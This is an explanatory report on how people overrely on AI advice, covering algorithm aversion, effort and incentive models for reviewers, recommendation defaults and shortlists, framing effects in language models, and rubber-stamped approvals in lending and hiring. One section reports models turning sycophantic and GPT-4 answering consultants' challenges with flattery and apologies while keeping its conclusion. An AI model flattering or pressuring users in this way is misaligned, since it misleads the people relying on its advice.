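A related effect, anchoring, occurs when the first piece of information a person receives has too much influence on their final judgment. Researchers often measure the influence of advice with a ratio called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If an officer first puts the bakery's risk of default at 10%, then sees the system's figure of 20% and settles on 15%, the officer has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely. People typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice. They would usually do better to go halfway if the adviser is about as good as they are and reached a view independently.

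In the pathology experiment, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did, and its influence grew under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues take this as evidence of anchoring, but a sensible person would also give roughly half the weight to the estimate of an equally good colleague.

Studies that vary when people see a recommendation give better evidence. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) cites two experiments in which people followed a recommendation more closely if they saw it at the start than if they saw it after making a provisional judgment. The recommendation is equally informative either way, so its timing should make little difference to someone who uses it only as information.

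### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

People sometimes trust machines too much, but they also reject good advice from them, so making people more sceptical is not always the remedy. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to act as a business school admissions officer and use details from real students' applications to predict how well the students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Participants first saw the model's performance on 15 students, their own performance, both or neither. They then chose whether to be paid according to their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

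In the admissions task, people's average errors were 15–29% larger than the model's. In a second task, ranking American states by their number of airline passengers, people's errors were almost twice as large. Of the 741 participants across five studies who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. Yet in every study that allowed the comparison, participants who had seen both were less likely to bet on the model than people who had never seen it perform. Seeing the model make mistakes reduced their confidence in it, but seeing a person make larger mistakes mostly did not reduce their confidence in the person.

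Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite pattern. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off the true figure, and let them revise their guesses. Participants who believed the advice came from an algorithm moved an average of 45% of the way towards it, compared with 30% for those who believed it came from other people. The effect also appeared in forecasts of song popularity and romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues asked other researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and those researchers expected participants to rely less on the algorithm than on people.

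The two sets of findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that in the aversion experiments, participants who had not seen the model err chose it more often than a human forecast. The participants in Logg's study had not seen the algorithm err either. Logg and colleagues also found that appreciation weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, instead of another person's, and among national security professionals who made forecasts regularly. These professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

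The kind of decision matters too. A meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, described by MIT Sloan, found that people prefer AI when they think that it is more capable than a person and that the task does not need a personal approach, as in predicting sales. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people are averse to AI if either condition fails. Another meta-analysis, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), covered 76,142 participants in consumer research and found a slight average aversion to AI (about a fifth of a standard deviation) that varied a lot with context. Both meta-analyses concern preferences, and someone who prefers a human adviser can still approve an AI's recommendation.

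In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and colleagues found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) summarises a review by Jason Burton and colleagues that lists five causes of algorithm aversion, including a lack of perceived control, false expectations and a lack of incentives to use the advice.

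For the small-business lender, this research suggests that officers will trust a new system at first and lose trust as they see it make mistakes. But a lender rarely learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so the mistakes officers see will mostly be bad approvals. They might become sceptical of the system's approvals while continuing to accept its refusals. The aversion experiments did not test this, because participants who received feedback saw the true result for every student or state in the practice round.

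### Advice from language models

In most of this research, the advice was a number or a single suggested answer. A large language model can instead write a page explaining why the bakery deserves its loan, and answer the officer's objections. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* argues that such fluent explanations make advice seem more credible. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that fluency and persuasiveness make automation bias more dangerous. It also notes that people use the same model for many kinds of task. An officer who has found a model excellent at summarising contracts may assume it is as good at judging loan applications.

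An explanation does not necessarily help the reader find mistakes. According to research that *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises, explanations can increase overreliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the whole task alone. If the model writes that sales fell by 30% in March and links to the bank statement, the officer can check that in seconds, but checking a claim that the owner understands the local market well might take an afternoon. *Trusting the Tool* also reports a finding that people given fluent assistance with knowledge work felt they understood a lot but learned the least.

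It is still unclear whether people overrely on language models more than on older systems, or by how much. These papers mostly build on earlier studies of other kinds of software, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance* says that existing ways of measuring overreliance don't fit language models well. A fair comparison would give two groups of officers the same recommendations, but show one group only a score and the other a written argument.

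### The cost of thinking

In the first aversion study, participants made their own forecasts whichever method they bet on, so relying on their own judgment took no extra work. A reviewer can accept an AI's advice with a click, but forming an independent view takes time and concentration. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) shows that this difference in effort alone can produce overreliance, even in a rational person who knows exactly how good the AI is.

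Their model extends earlier work by Gagan Bansal and colleagues. A reviewer either accepts the AI's answer or works the case out independently. The reviewer gains γ if the final decision is right and loses β if it is wrong. A reviewer who works the case out also loses λ for the effort, whatever the result.

| Reviewer's choice | Decision is right | Decision is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the AI's answer | γ | −β |
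| Work it out | γ − λ | −β − λ |

Let P_AI be the probability that the AI is right and P_H the probability that the reviewer would be right after working it out. The expected payoffs are:

- Accept: P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β, which equals P_AI × (γ + β) − β
- Work it out: P_H × (γ + β) − β − λ

The reviewer accepts if the first is at least as large as the second. Cancelling −β and dividing by γ + β gives the condition:

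P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

Without the last term, the reviewer would accept only when the AI was at least as accurate. The cost of effort lowers that bar.

Suppose the officer would judge 85% of applications like the bakery's correctly after reading the file, and the AI 80%. A right decision is worth 1 to the officer, a wrong one is worth −1, and the effort of reading the file subtracts 0.2. The threshold for accepting the AI's recommendation is then 0.85 − 0.2/2 = 0.75. The AI's 0.80 is above it, so the officer accepts, despite knowing that their own judgment would be more accurate. Accepting is worth 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 on average, while reading the file is worth 0.85 − 0.15 − 0.20 = 0.50.

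Telling this officer to trust the AI less would not help, because the officer already knows that it is less accurate. To get the officer to read files like this one, the lender would have to reduce the effort of reading to below 0.1 or raise the combined stakes, γ + β, from 2 to more than 4. Easily checked explanations reduce overreliance because they lower λ, while a heavy workload raises λ and increases overreliance.

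Holstein and colleagues call this a misalignment of incentives, but whether it is one depends on how much the decision is worth to the firm. If the lender cared about the loan no more than the officer does, and gave full weight to the officer's effort, it should also want the officer to accept the AI's recommendation, because five extra correct decisions in a hundred would not be worth the work. But lenders usually have much more at stake than their officers. If a right decision were worth 10 to the lender and a wrong one lost it 10, raising accuracy from 80% to 85% would gain it 1.0 on average, for an effort of only 0.2. The lender would then want the officer to read the file, but the officer would still prefer not to.

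The model also leaves out much of what real reviewers do. In the model, the officer can't take a quick look at just the two most doubtful pages of a file, and knows both probabilities before opening it. Real officers often discover that they have information the system lacks only by reading the file, which the model treats as optional.

### An experiment with bonuses

Holstein and colleagues propose paying the reviewer a bonus, θ, for working a case out and getting it right. The threshold then becomes:

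P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ × P_H − λ)/(γ + β)

A bonus of λ/P_H exactly cancels the cost of effort. For the officer above, that is 0.2/0.85, or about 0.24. Too large a bonus causes the opposite problem. At 0.5, the threshold rises to about 0.96, so the officer would work alone even when the AI was right 95% of the time.

To test the idea, the researchers recruited 180 paid participants through the website Prolific. Each had five minutes to sort up to 30 images of objects, distorted by noise, into 16 categories. For each image, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and either accepted the answer or went to another screen to choose a category themselves. The researchers picked ten images on which people usually did better than the AI, ten on which the AI usually did better, and ten on which they were about equal.

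The 60 people in the baseline group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. Those in the *static bonus* group earned 3 pence for a correct answer and another 3 if they had worked it out themselves. Those in the *dynamic bonus* group also earned 3 pence for a correct answer and could earn a 6-pence bonus, but only on images where the AI had low confidence. The maximum pay was the same for everyone.

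| | Baseline | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying the task | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI usually beats people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Average number of images finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Chose to work alone, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

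Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance on the AI, but accuracy rose only with the dynamic bonus. It rose most on the images where people had an advantage over the AI, which is where a firm would most want its reviewers to think.

The static bonus mostly led people to appear independent of the AI. Participants chose to work alone and then often entered the answer the AI had just shown them. One explained that if the AI agreed, "I would go ahead and take the additional bonus payment". Some of the matching answers must have been honest agreement, because people and the AI are often both right about an easy image, but the comments suggest that many were not. A lender that paid its officers for each "independent review" could expect the same behaviour, and its records would make it look as if officers relied on the AI much less than before.

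The evidence that the dynamic bonus improved accuracy is weaker than the evidence that it reduced reliance on the AI. The bonus raised overall accuracy by one percentage point, or 0.09 standard deviations. Holstein and colleagues report this as highly significant after giving more weight to participants whose results were more precise, but an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60 people could not distinguish a difference this small from chance. The same is true of the larger gain on images where people beat the AI. The drop in reliance was large enough to show clearly in either kind of test.

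The dynamic bonus also slowed people down and increased their mental workload. Multiplying average accuracy by the average number of images finished gives roughly 16.3 correct answers per person at baseline, 17.0 with the static bonus and 15.4 with the dynamic one. So a firm that cared about correct decisions per hour might rank the three schemes in the opposite order.

Sorting blurry pictures for small payments is also very different from approving loans. The participants needed no expertise, weren't risking their careers and had no customers waiting. Holstein and colleagues expect the effort problem to be worse in medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation, where caseloads are heavy and pay may not reflect the value of independent judgment. They acknowledge that bonuses would be harder to introduce where employees have fixed salaries or where decisions take a long time to show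 results. Both conditions are common in small-business lending.

### The recommendation as a reference point

The effort model explains why an officer might not open the file, but not why a fearful officer who has read about the bakery and doubts that it can repay approves the loan anyway. McLaughlin and Spiess offer an economic model of people like this, in which a recommendation provides information and also becomes a reference point. A mistake made by departing from the recommendation hurts more than the same mistake made by following it.

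They give two reasons why this might happen. The first is institutional. A bad outcome can lead to an audit, and a decision that went against the recommendation is harder to defend. A manager whose new employee turns out badly can explain the choice more easily if the hiring software recommended that person. The second reason is psychological. According to prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed in the 1970s, people judge outcomes relative to a reference point, and losses affect them more than gains of the same size. If the recommended action sets the reference point, a person compares each result with what would have happened if they had followed the advice.

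In lending, refusing is the safe choice and approving is the risky one. Suppose that refusing a good borrower costs the lender 1 in lost profit, while approving a bad one costs 4. The lender does best to approve whenever the probability of default is at most 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. An officer who shared the lender's goals would apply this limit to every file. The AI's recommendation could change the officer's estimate of the risk, but not how much risk the officer would accept.

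Now suppose losses relative to the recommendation count double. If the system recommends refusal, approving a borrower who then defaults feels like a loss of 8 instead of 4, so the officer approves only if the risk is at most 1/(1 + 8), or about 11%. If the system recommends approval, refusing a borrower who would have repaid feels like a loss of 2 instead of 1, so the officer approves if the risk is at most 2/(2 + 4), or about 33%.

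The officer has therefore become too responsive to the advice. Suppose the officer puts a business's risk at 15% after considering everything, including the recommendation. The lender would want to approve it, but the officer refuses if the system recommends refusal. If the officer puts the risk at 30%, the lender would want a refusal, but the officer approves if the system recommends approval. What the officer has learned from meeting the owner or visiting the shop changes the decision only if it moves the risk outside the range from 11% to 33%. Within that range, the officer would fail the evidence test. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this can make a recommendation worse than none, for example when the officer has much more information than the system but is very reluctant to contradict it.

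In the main version of the model, an override has a downside for the officer only if it turns out to be wrong, so an officer who was certain that a recommendation was mistaken would still override it. McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a version in which every override has a downside, and there people sometimes follow recommendations they know are mistaken. This version seems closer to the fearful officer's position, since a lender that requires a written justification requires it even when the officer is right.

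Loan officers may find it easier to override the system when it recommends approving a loan than when it recommends refusing one. An officer who approves a loan against the system's advice risks a default that everyone can see, while a mistaken refusal usually stays hidden. This may not hold if managers also blame officers for lost business, as the fearful officer's managers do.

Some evidence comes from real bail decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess cite research by Alex Albright (2023), who isolated the effect of recommendations on these decisions and found that the recommendations changed how judges weighed risks. This effect is hard to distinguish from persuasion, because a recommendation can change a person's beliefs and their willingness to take a risk at the same time.

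### Withholding uncertain recommendations

If a recommendation can do harm as well as good, a firm should sometimes withhold it. McLaughlin and Spiess propose that the system make no recommendation in the cases where it is least certain. A recommendation that is barely better than a coin toss gives the officer little information, but the officer may still be afraid to contradict it. Withholding it loses that small amount of information and lets the officer use everything else they know. Much more information would be lost by withholding a recommendation when the system is very confident.

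The same reasoning applies to risk scores. If the system shows a 21% risk of default and everyone knows the lender's limit is 20%, the officer will read the score as advice to refuse. McLaughlin and Spiess show that when a reviewer fears contradicting such advice, hiding scores near the limit can produce better decisions, even though the reviewer knows less. Hiding the score could never help a reviewer who only cared about getting the decision right.

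*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (2024) tested different ways of giving recommendations in an online hiring game that 1,083 people completed. Each player decided whether to hire each of 25 imaginary applicants. The player knew which job an applicant wanted, and the algorithm knew the applicant's personality type. Either fact alone was enough to decide correctly 76% of the time. All the engineers were good hires, so players didn't need help with them, but the job was much less informative for applicants in sales and communications.

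Players made the right decision 69.5% of the time without an algorithm. This rose to 76.2% when an algorithm always recommended the choice most likely to be right based on personality, which was no better than the algorithm could have done alone. Players did best, at 78.8%, when the algorithm withheld its recommendation for the two of five personality types where their own information was more useful.

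But players did best, at 81.6%, with an algorithm that always gave a recommendation. Its designers had considered only the applicants who weren't engineers and chosen the recommendations that worked best for them. The algorithm would have made worse decisions alone, because it advised against hiring some good engineers, but players could overrule it in those cases. A fourth version took the same approach but withheld some recommendations, and it scored 80.1%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the best result. A lender that knew which kinds of application its officers find difficult could try designing its recommendations around those.

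The game provides only modest evidence for withholding recommendations. It doesn't show that fear of contradicting the algorithm was the problem, because nobody audited the players or asked them to justify an override. Players could also learn something from the lack of a recommendation, since they could look up which personality types it applied to. Loan officers might take "no recommendation" to mean that the system had found something wrong with the applicant, and then treat it as another recommendation to refuse.

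Both withholding recommendations and the dynamic bonus also depend on the system accurately estimating when it is likely to be wrong. If it is overconfident about businesses less than two years old, it will recommend approving the new bakery and offer the officer no bonus for checking.

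## How do filtering, ranking and defaults narrow a choice before a person makes it?

Software can shape a decision well before it recommends anything. Suppose a manufacturer needs a new supplier of cardboard boxes, and 40 companies could do the job. The purchasing software shows the procurement manager a ranked list of three, each with a short summary, and the first is already selected. The manager spends an hour comparing the three and signs a contract with one. Nobody rushed the manager or ruled out a supplier, but the manager never considered the other 37 because the software didn't show them.

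In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the business executive Tony Bader argues that if AI has ranked the options, summarised the evidence and set a default, much of the choosing happens before anyone clicks "approve". A signature shows who is accountable for the decision, but not who shaped it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the manager has all the formal authority, but much of the real authority lies in how the shortlist was produced. Bader's article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure how much of the choosing happens before approval.

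### From forty suppliers to three

The choice begins to narrow with the evidence the software uses. Suppose it reads prices, delivery records and quality certificates, but not the warehouse staff's notes, which mention that one supplier sends a van the same afternoon whenever something goes wrong. That supplier may still reach the shortlist, but the shortlist won't include the best reason for choosing it.

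Dropping options narrows the choice more. The manager might easily pass the evidence test on the three remaining suppliers by switching from one to another as soon as bad news arrived. But if one of the other 37 halved its prices, that could change the decision only if the software detected it.

The cut can also be fairly arbitrary. *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025), a study of hiring software, compared rankings based on a single score with "rank sets", which show the range of positions a candidate could hold given the uncertainty in the scores. The two generally agreed poorly. Their overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.714 for a pharmaceutical warehouse job but only 0.002 for a sales executive job. Suppliers with nearly equal scores would raise the same problem, because the fourth might be just as good as the third.

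Ranking the three suppliers keeps them all available but draws attention away from the lower ones. The default removes the need to decide, because the manager gets the first supplier by doing nothing. The wording of the summaries makes the manager less likely to see the trade-off in certain ways. "Late with 4% of deliveries" and "on time with 96%" state the same fact, but the first makes a cheap supplier look riskier.

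This filtering doesn't have to be bad for the manufacturer. Reading forty files might take a week, and if the software uses the same criteria as the manager, the manager loses little by never seeing the supplier ranked fortieth. If the filter were unrelated to those criteria, the three suppliers it kept would include the manager's favourite only 7.5% of the time. Most real filters presumably fall between these two cases, but the manager can't tell where by studying the three remaining suppliers.

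### What order and defaults do to professionals

Much of the research on order and defaults involves shoppers, but some good studies involve people doing their jobs. Every Monday, the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, emails a list of its new papers to more than 23,000 subscribers. The order used to depend on when each paper got through the paperwork, which was effectively random. Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues found in *It's Good to Be First* (2017) that being listed first brought a paper 33% more views, about 30% more downloads and 27% more citations. They think readers short of time skim the first few entries. The order therefore affected a professional judgment, the choice of which papers to cite. The effect on the procurement manager would probably be smaller, because a supplier contract gets more scrutiny than an email.

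Some of the best evidence on defaults comes from medicine. In *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021) changed the number of tablets that appeared automatically in new opioid prescriptions at 18 of 36 clinics and emergency departments in New York. The old default was usually 30 or blank, and the new one was 10. Prescribers could still type in any other number. The share of prescriptions for ten tablets or fewer rose by 7.6 percentage points more at these sites than at the other 18. The effect grew slightly after six months, so prescribers didn't seem to be learning to ignore the default. But 46% of prescriptions at the sites with the new default were still for more than ten tablets.

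A default had a much larger effect when an algorithm also chose the cases. In *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to identify patients with advanced cancer who might benefit from palliative care. At seven clinics in Tennessee, the referral went ahead unless the clinician opted out within 48 hours and gave a reason. Clinicians let 89.5% of the referrals stand, and 44% of patients saw a palliative care specialist, compared with 8% at eight clinics where clinicians had to make the referral themselves.

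That difference can't be attributed to the default alone, because a nurse also phoned the patients to offer the visit. Clinicians stopped about one referral in ten, but more than a third of the patients who were then due a call didn't agree to a visit. The clinicians and patients faced different questions, but the gap suggests that silence is weak evidence of agreement. The default may still have been good for patients. Fewer of those who died had received cancer drugs in their last two weeks, though patients' reported quality of life didn't improve.

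Without the default, prescribers in one trial would still have had to choose a number of tablets, and many had their own habits. In the other trial, most of the palliative care referrals would not have happened. A procurement manager who knows the box suppliers well is probably more like the prescribers, while one who has never heard of them may keep the preselected supplier.

Presentation can also change how people judge without changing how often they are right. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) compared a system that recommended an answer with one built around weighing hypotheses, in an online experiment with 290 people. Performance was the same, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence before deciding and made a different mix of errors. Experts were as susceptible to these effects as novices. A firm that checked only its managers' accuracy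 would not have detected these differences.

### When a language model draws up the list

Presentation can also sway a language model that builds a shortlist. Most of the evidence comes from consumer goods, so it is unclear how far it applies to business purchasing. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked three commercial models to recommend skincare products. When the specifications were identical, the models recommended well-known brands every time. But this advantage disappeared when a competitor's rating was less than a tenth of a star higher, so the brand name worked mostly as a tie-breaker. Authoritative marketing language, including made-up clinical evidence, had about the same effect as a rating 0.17 stars higher.

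*Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) found that claims of popularity such as "Sold 50k+ units" reduced models' accuracy in a shopping task by 18.5% to 24.5%. Similar claims reduced accuracy in a professional task, reviewing academic papers, by 8.0% to 25.5%. A box supplier might therefore have a better chance of reaching the top three by adding such claims to its brochure than by improving its boxes.

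AI agents that choose from a list can be more sensitive to its layout than people are. In *Nudging Decision Models* (2026), three fast decision models chose a consumer product between 97.5% and 99.9% of the time when it was preselected. *The Default Trap* (2026) found that reversing the order of a list made agents 63 to 98 percentage points less likely to pick the option they had previously favoured. If the manufacturer let one agent compile the shortlist and another choose from it, the order in which a database listed suppliers might determine who supplied its boxes.

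### The behavioural feasible set

These effects are mostly accidental, but developers also train their models to favour some kinds of answer. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Taejin Park (2026) of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, asks which recommendations a firm can get from a commercial model at all.

If someone puts the same dilemma to a model many times, it will recommend each option some share of the time. Park calls the shares under neutral wording the baseline. A firm can change them by adding instructions or background information, but only within limits set by *alignment*, the training that steers a model towards values such as safety and honesty. The behavioural feasible set contains every mix of recommendations within those limits:

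F(x) = { p : D(p ‖ p₀) ≤ κ(x) }

Here x is the decision, p₀ is the baseline mix of recommendations and p is another mix. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and κ is the furthest the model can move from p₀ on that decision.

Suppose there are two options and the model recommends option B with probability p₀ at baseline, where p₀ is at least one half. Making it favour option A instead requires

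κ ≥ ½ ln[1 / (4p₀(1 − p₀))]

The model has to move further when its baseline is more one-sided. The minimum is 0.51 if the model recommends B 90% of the time, 1.61 at 99%, and 2.76 at 99.9%.

Nobody outside the developer can observe κ, so Park tested whether models reversed their recommendations under pressure. The test used 20 business dilemmas about physical safety, honesty, privacy, fairness, autonomy and harm to third parties. In one, an audit finds that a supplier's working conditions are legal in its country but below the company's standards. The company can keep the supplier (option A) or pay more for one that meets the standards (option B). In every dilemma, A serves a legitimate business aim and B fits the values developers say they train for.

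Park put each dilemma to each model 50 times in neutral wording. Each model then answered it 50 more times under each of three pressures: shareholders demanding profits, imminent bankruptcy, and competitors gaining an advantage by choosing option A. Two of the models were versions of Meta's Llama, one from before alignment training and one from after.

| | Llama before alignment | Llama after alignment | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
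|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas where the model chose B at least half the time at baseline | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Reversals to A under pressure in those dilemmas | 20 of 30 (67%) | 5 of 57 (9%) | 15 of 60 (25%) | 1 of 60 (2%) |

Neither commercial model reversed its recommendation on any question of physical safety or honesty. On harm to third parties, GPT reversed in seven of nine cases and Claude in one. In the supplier dilemma, both models always recommended switching supplier at baseline. When the company faced bankruptcy, Claude still always recommended switching, but GPT never did. Two companies in the same crisis could therefore get opposite advice because they bought different models.

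In a second experiment, both versions of Llama ranked the interests of shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability in eight business decisions, including the choice of suppliers for a major contract. Before alignment, the model ranked shareholders first 69% of the time and customers 8%. After alignment, it ranked shareholders first 28% of the time and customers 42%. Alignment changed which interests the model favored, but the average weights remained about as unequal as before.

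Park concludes that firms inherit value judgments from their vendors. The developer sets the model's limits in training, the firm writes instructions and designs the workflow, and the employee asks the questions. The firm and its employees can adjust the model's behavior within those limits but can't widen them, though they remain responsible for the decision. Park calls this *stacked delegation*. It wouldn't apply in the same way to a company that ran its own model and controlled its alignment.

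The comparison between the two Llama models is the best evidence that alignment causes the rigidity, but it is weaker than it looks. The unaligned version chose B 49% of the time overall, so it may have been open to either option or answering almost at random. Even in the ten dilemmas where it leaned towards B, it chose B only 58% of the time on average. With 50 answers per condition, chance typically moves such a figure by about seven percentage points, so some of the model's 20 reversals may have been due to chance.

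Park also claims that "prompting harder" is no remedy where a model never reverses. Three short prompts can't establish that, especially when the models had to answer with a single letter and option B always came second. The commercial models were also small and older than the best available in late 2026. Park says that balanced priorities among stakeholders are not close to the model's baseline, but by Park's own formula, the minimum κ for perfectly equal weights is only about 0.05. Instructions might correct the tilt fairly easily, but the experiment didn't test any.

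Rigidity isn't always a fault, either. Shareholders' demands for profit are not evidence about whether contaminated food is safe, and a good human adviser might also give the same answer every time. Rigidity becomes a problem when the firm has a good reason that the model can't take into account. Even so, models differ enough that a firm should find out which way its model leans.

Models may also have biases that no developer chose. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) gave seven leading models strategic choices, such as competing on distinctive products or on low cost. Nearly all favoured distinctive products, long-term thinking and using AI to assist workers instead of replacing them. In further tests on one model, adding context about the company shifted the share of trendy answers by 11% on average. Better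 prompts barely affected two of the seven choices, and most of their effect on the other five came from reversing the order of the options.

Long-term thinking may suit most companies, so the models weren't necessarily wrong, and the study has no human managers to compare them with. But a manager who asks whether their company should compete on price may get much the same answer as a manager at any other company.

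### Summaries, drafts and arguments

Few managers will read three complete supplier files if a model can summarise them. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise news interviews and consumer product reviews. The summaries changed the tone of the original in 21.86% of cases and gave too much weight to its beginning in 5.94%. In product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. The four models were old or small, and another model judged the tone, so it may have misclassified some of the changes. No one in the study made a decision based on the summaries.

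Tone matters partly because it can change a model's own advice. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) gave models the same probabilities in high-stakes decisions, worded as gains or as losses. The advice changed category in 32.4% of 6,644 cases. Usually it moved between "uncertain" and a definite answer, and at most 171 cases, under 3%, switched between yes and no. A model given "late with 4% of deliveries" might therefore advise against a supplier, when "on time with 96%" would have led it to answer "uncertain".

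Models differ in how sensitive they are to gain and loss wording. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) found that two of its six models kept gaps of 28 to 66 percentage points between the two wordings even when they could look up more information. It also cites a 2026 study by Ge and colleagues in which reasoning models were largely insensitive to such wording.

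Writing with a model can also weaken the views a person expresses. In an experiment in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), participants wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. Essays that took no side were 68.9% more common among people who relied heavily on a model than among those who didn't use one. If an analyst relies heavily on a model to draft a memo about the box suppliers, the manager may never learn that the analyst thought one of them was a bad idea.

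A manager who doubts a summary can question the model, but its reply may not help much. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested whether models changed their positions when users argued with them, and reported that newer models showed a trend towards sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes roughly the opposite result in a study where 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. When they challenged its analysis, it responded with more statistics, then with apologies and flattery, and kept its original conclusion.

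Stephen Downes, who writes about learning technology, objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer, in which case defending the original analysis was reasonable. The tactics in the transcripts also don't show how many consultants changed their minds. Together, the two studies still suggest that neither a model's agreement nor its persistence is good evidence that its summary was right, so the manager would do better to open the supplier's file.

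### Doesn't every shortlist do this?

Before the manufacturer bought its software, an assistant probably drew up a shortlist that left out 37 of the forty suppliers, put one first and described the others in a few words. Any way of presenting forty companies favours some of them, and even alphabetical order helps those whose names come early in the alphabet.

The objection is largely right. The NBER's mailing list and the opioid default had nothing to do with AI, and the palliative care algorithm just added up risk factors. Human advisers follow fashions too. *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) suggests that AI advice may be "an old problem in a new medium". It cites the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington, who argue that consultants often create only an impression of value. So the software's influence on the manager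 is not in itself a fault. As with nudges, some of that influence is harmless and some is useful.

Replacing a human assistant with software mainly changes how far a mistake spreads. An assistant might prepare a few shortlists a week, while one ranking rule can determine every shortlist in a company, and its competitors may use the same model. Suppose ten companies each have an assistant with a 20% chance of wrongly dropping a particular good supplier. If the assistants work independently, the chance that all ten drop it is about one in ten million. If the companies instead use the same software with the same error rate, and it makes the same mistake for each of them, the chance is 20%. Real assistants aren't fully independent, because they read the same trade magazines and talk to the same salespeople, but they probably differ more than ten copies of one model.

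Software could make this narrowing either easier or harder to see than a human assistant does. The manager knows that the assistant left companies out, can ask about the one in fourth place, and may have learned over the years that the assistant dislikes small firms. A list on a screen is easier to mistake for the whole market. But researchers can ask a model the same question 50 times with the options reversed, which nobody can do with an assistant. Software can also record all forty suppliers and the score that ruled out each rejected one. Bader recommends that firms examine what a system ranked, filtered, summarised or set as the default, as well as who approved the result. Even with that record, a manufacturer using a commercial model could see which suppliers the model dropped but not the training that led it to drop them, and the vendor's next update could produce a different three.

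## How does human approval become a formality inside a firm?

A credit officer may want to weigh every application and still end up confirming nearly everything the system recommends, because of how the lender organises the work. The lender decides how many files each officer gets, how fast they must finish them, what managers reward and punish, and how much practice officers get at judging loans themselves. It can get all of these wrong without anyone intending to weaken the review.

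### 120 files in seven hours

Suppose the lender gives an officer 120 files for a seven-hour day. That leaves 3.5 minutes a file, even if the officer makes no phone calls and asks colleagues no questions. If it takes 12 minutes to read the bank statements and tax returns in each file properly, reading all 120 files would take 24 hours.

So the officer has to choose which files to read properly. If confirming a recommendation after a glance takes one minute, the officer can read 27 files properly and confirm the other 93. Overriding a recommendation requires a written justification. If that adds eight minutes, five overrides cut the number of files the officer can read properly from 27 to 23, leaving less time to find other mistakes.

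Suppose the system is wrong about 10% of the applications, or 12 of the 120. An officer who picked 27 files at random would see two or three of those mistakes and approve the rest without reading them. An officer who knew which files were doubtful could catch far more in the same time, so a heavy caseload does the most damage when the officer has no good way to choose what to read.

An officer who read everything could finish 35 files a day. If the lender installs the software and raises the quota from 35 to 120, it has assumed that officers will not read most of the files, even if its written policy requires them to. If officers kept reading every file, the lender might still gain from better decisions, but it would save little on salaries.

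Speed targets can make this worse over time. If managers base the target on last quarter's average, one-minute confirmations lower the target and make careful readers look slow. Officers then have a reason to confirm quickly even when they have time to read more.

### Red, amber and green

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, found something similar in recruitment. For its March 2026 report, *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO heard from more than 30 employers that volunteered to describe how they used automated tools to choose among job applicants. Most thought their tools only supported decisions. Hiring managers looked at candidates' scores, usually on a dashboard, and selected people for the next stage by hand. But the evidence indicated that the employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions, according to the report's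 chapter *Meaningful human involvement*.

In the chapter's case study, a tool labels each candidate red, amber or green and gives the manager a copy of the candidate's answers. The manager has been trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates, may review some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red rejections rubber-stamped, and therefore solely automated, even though a person clicked the button.

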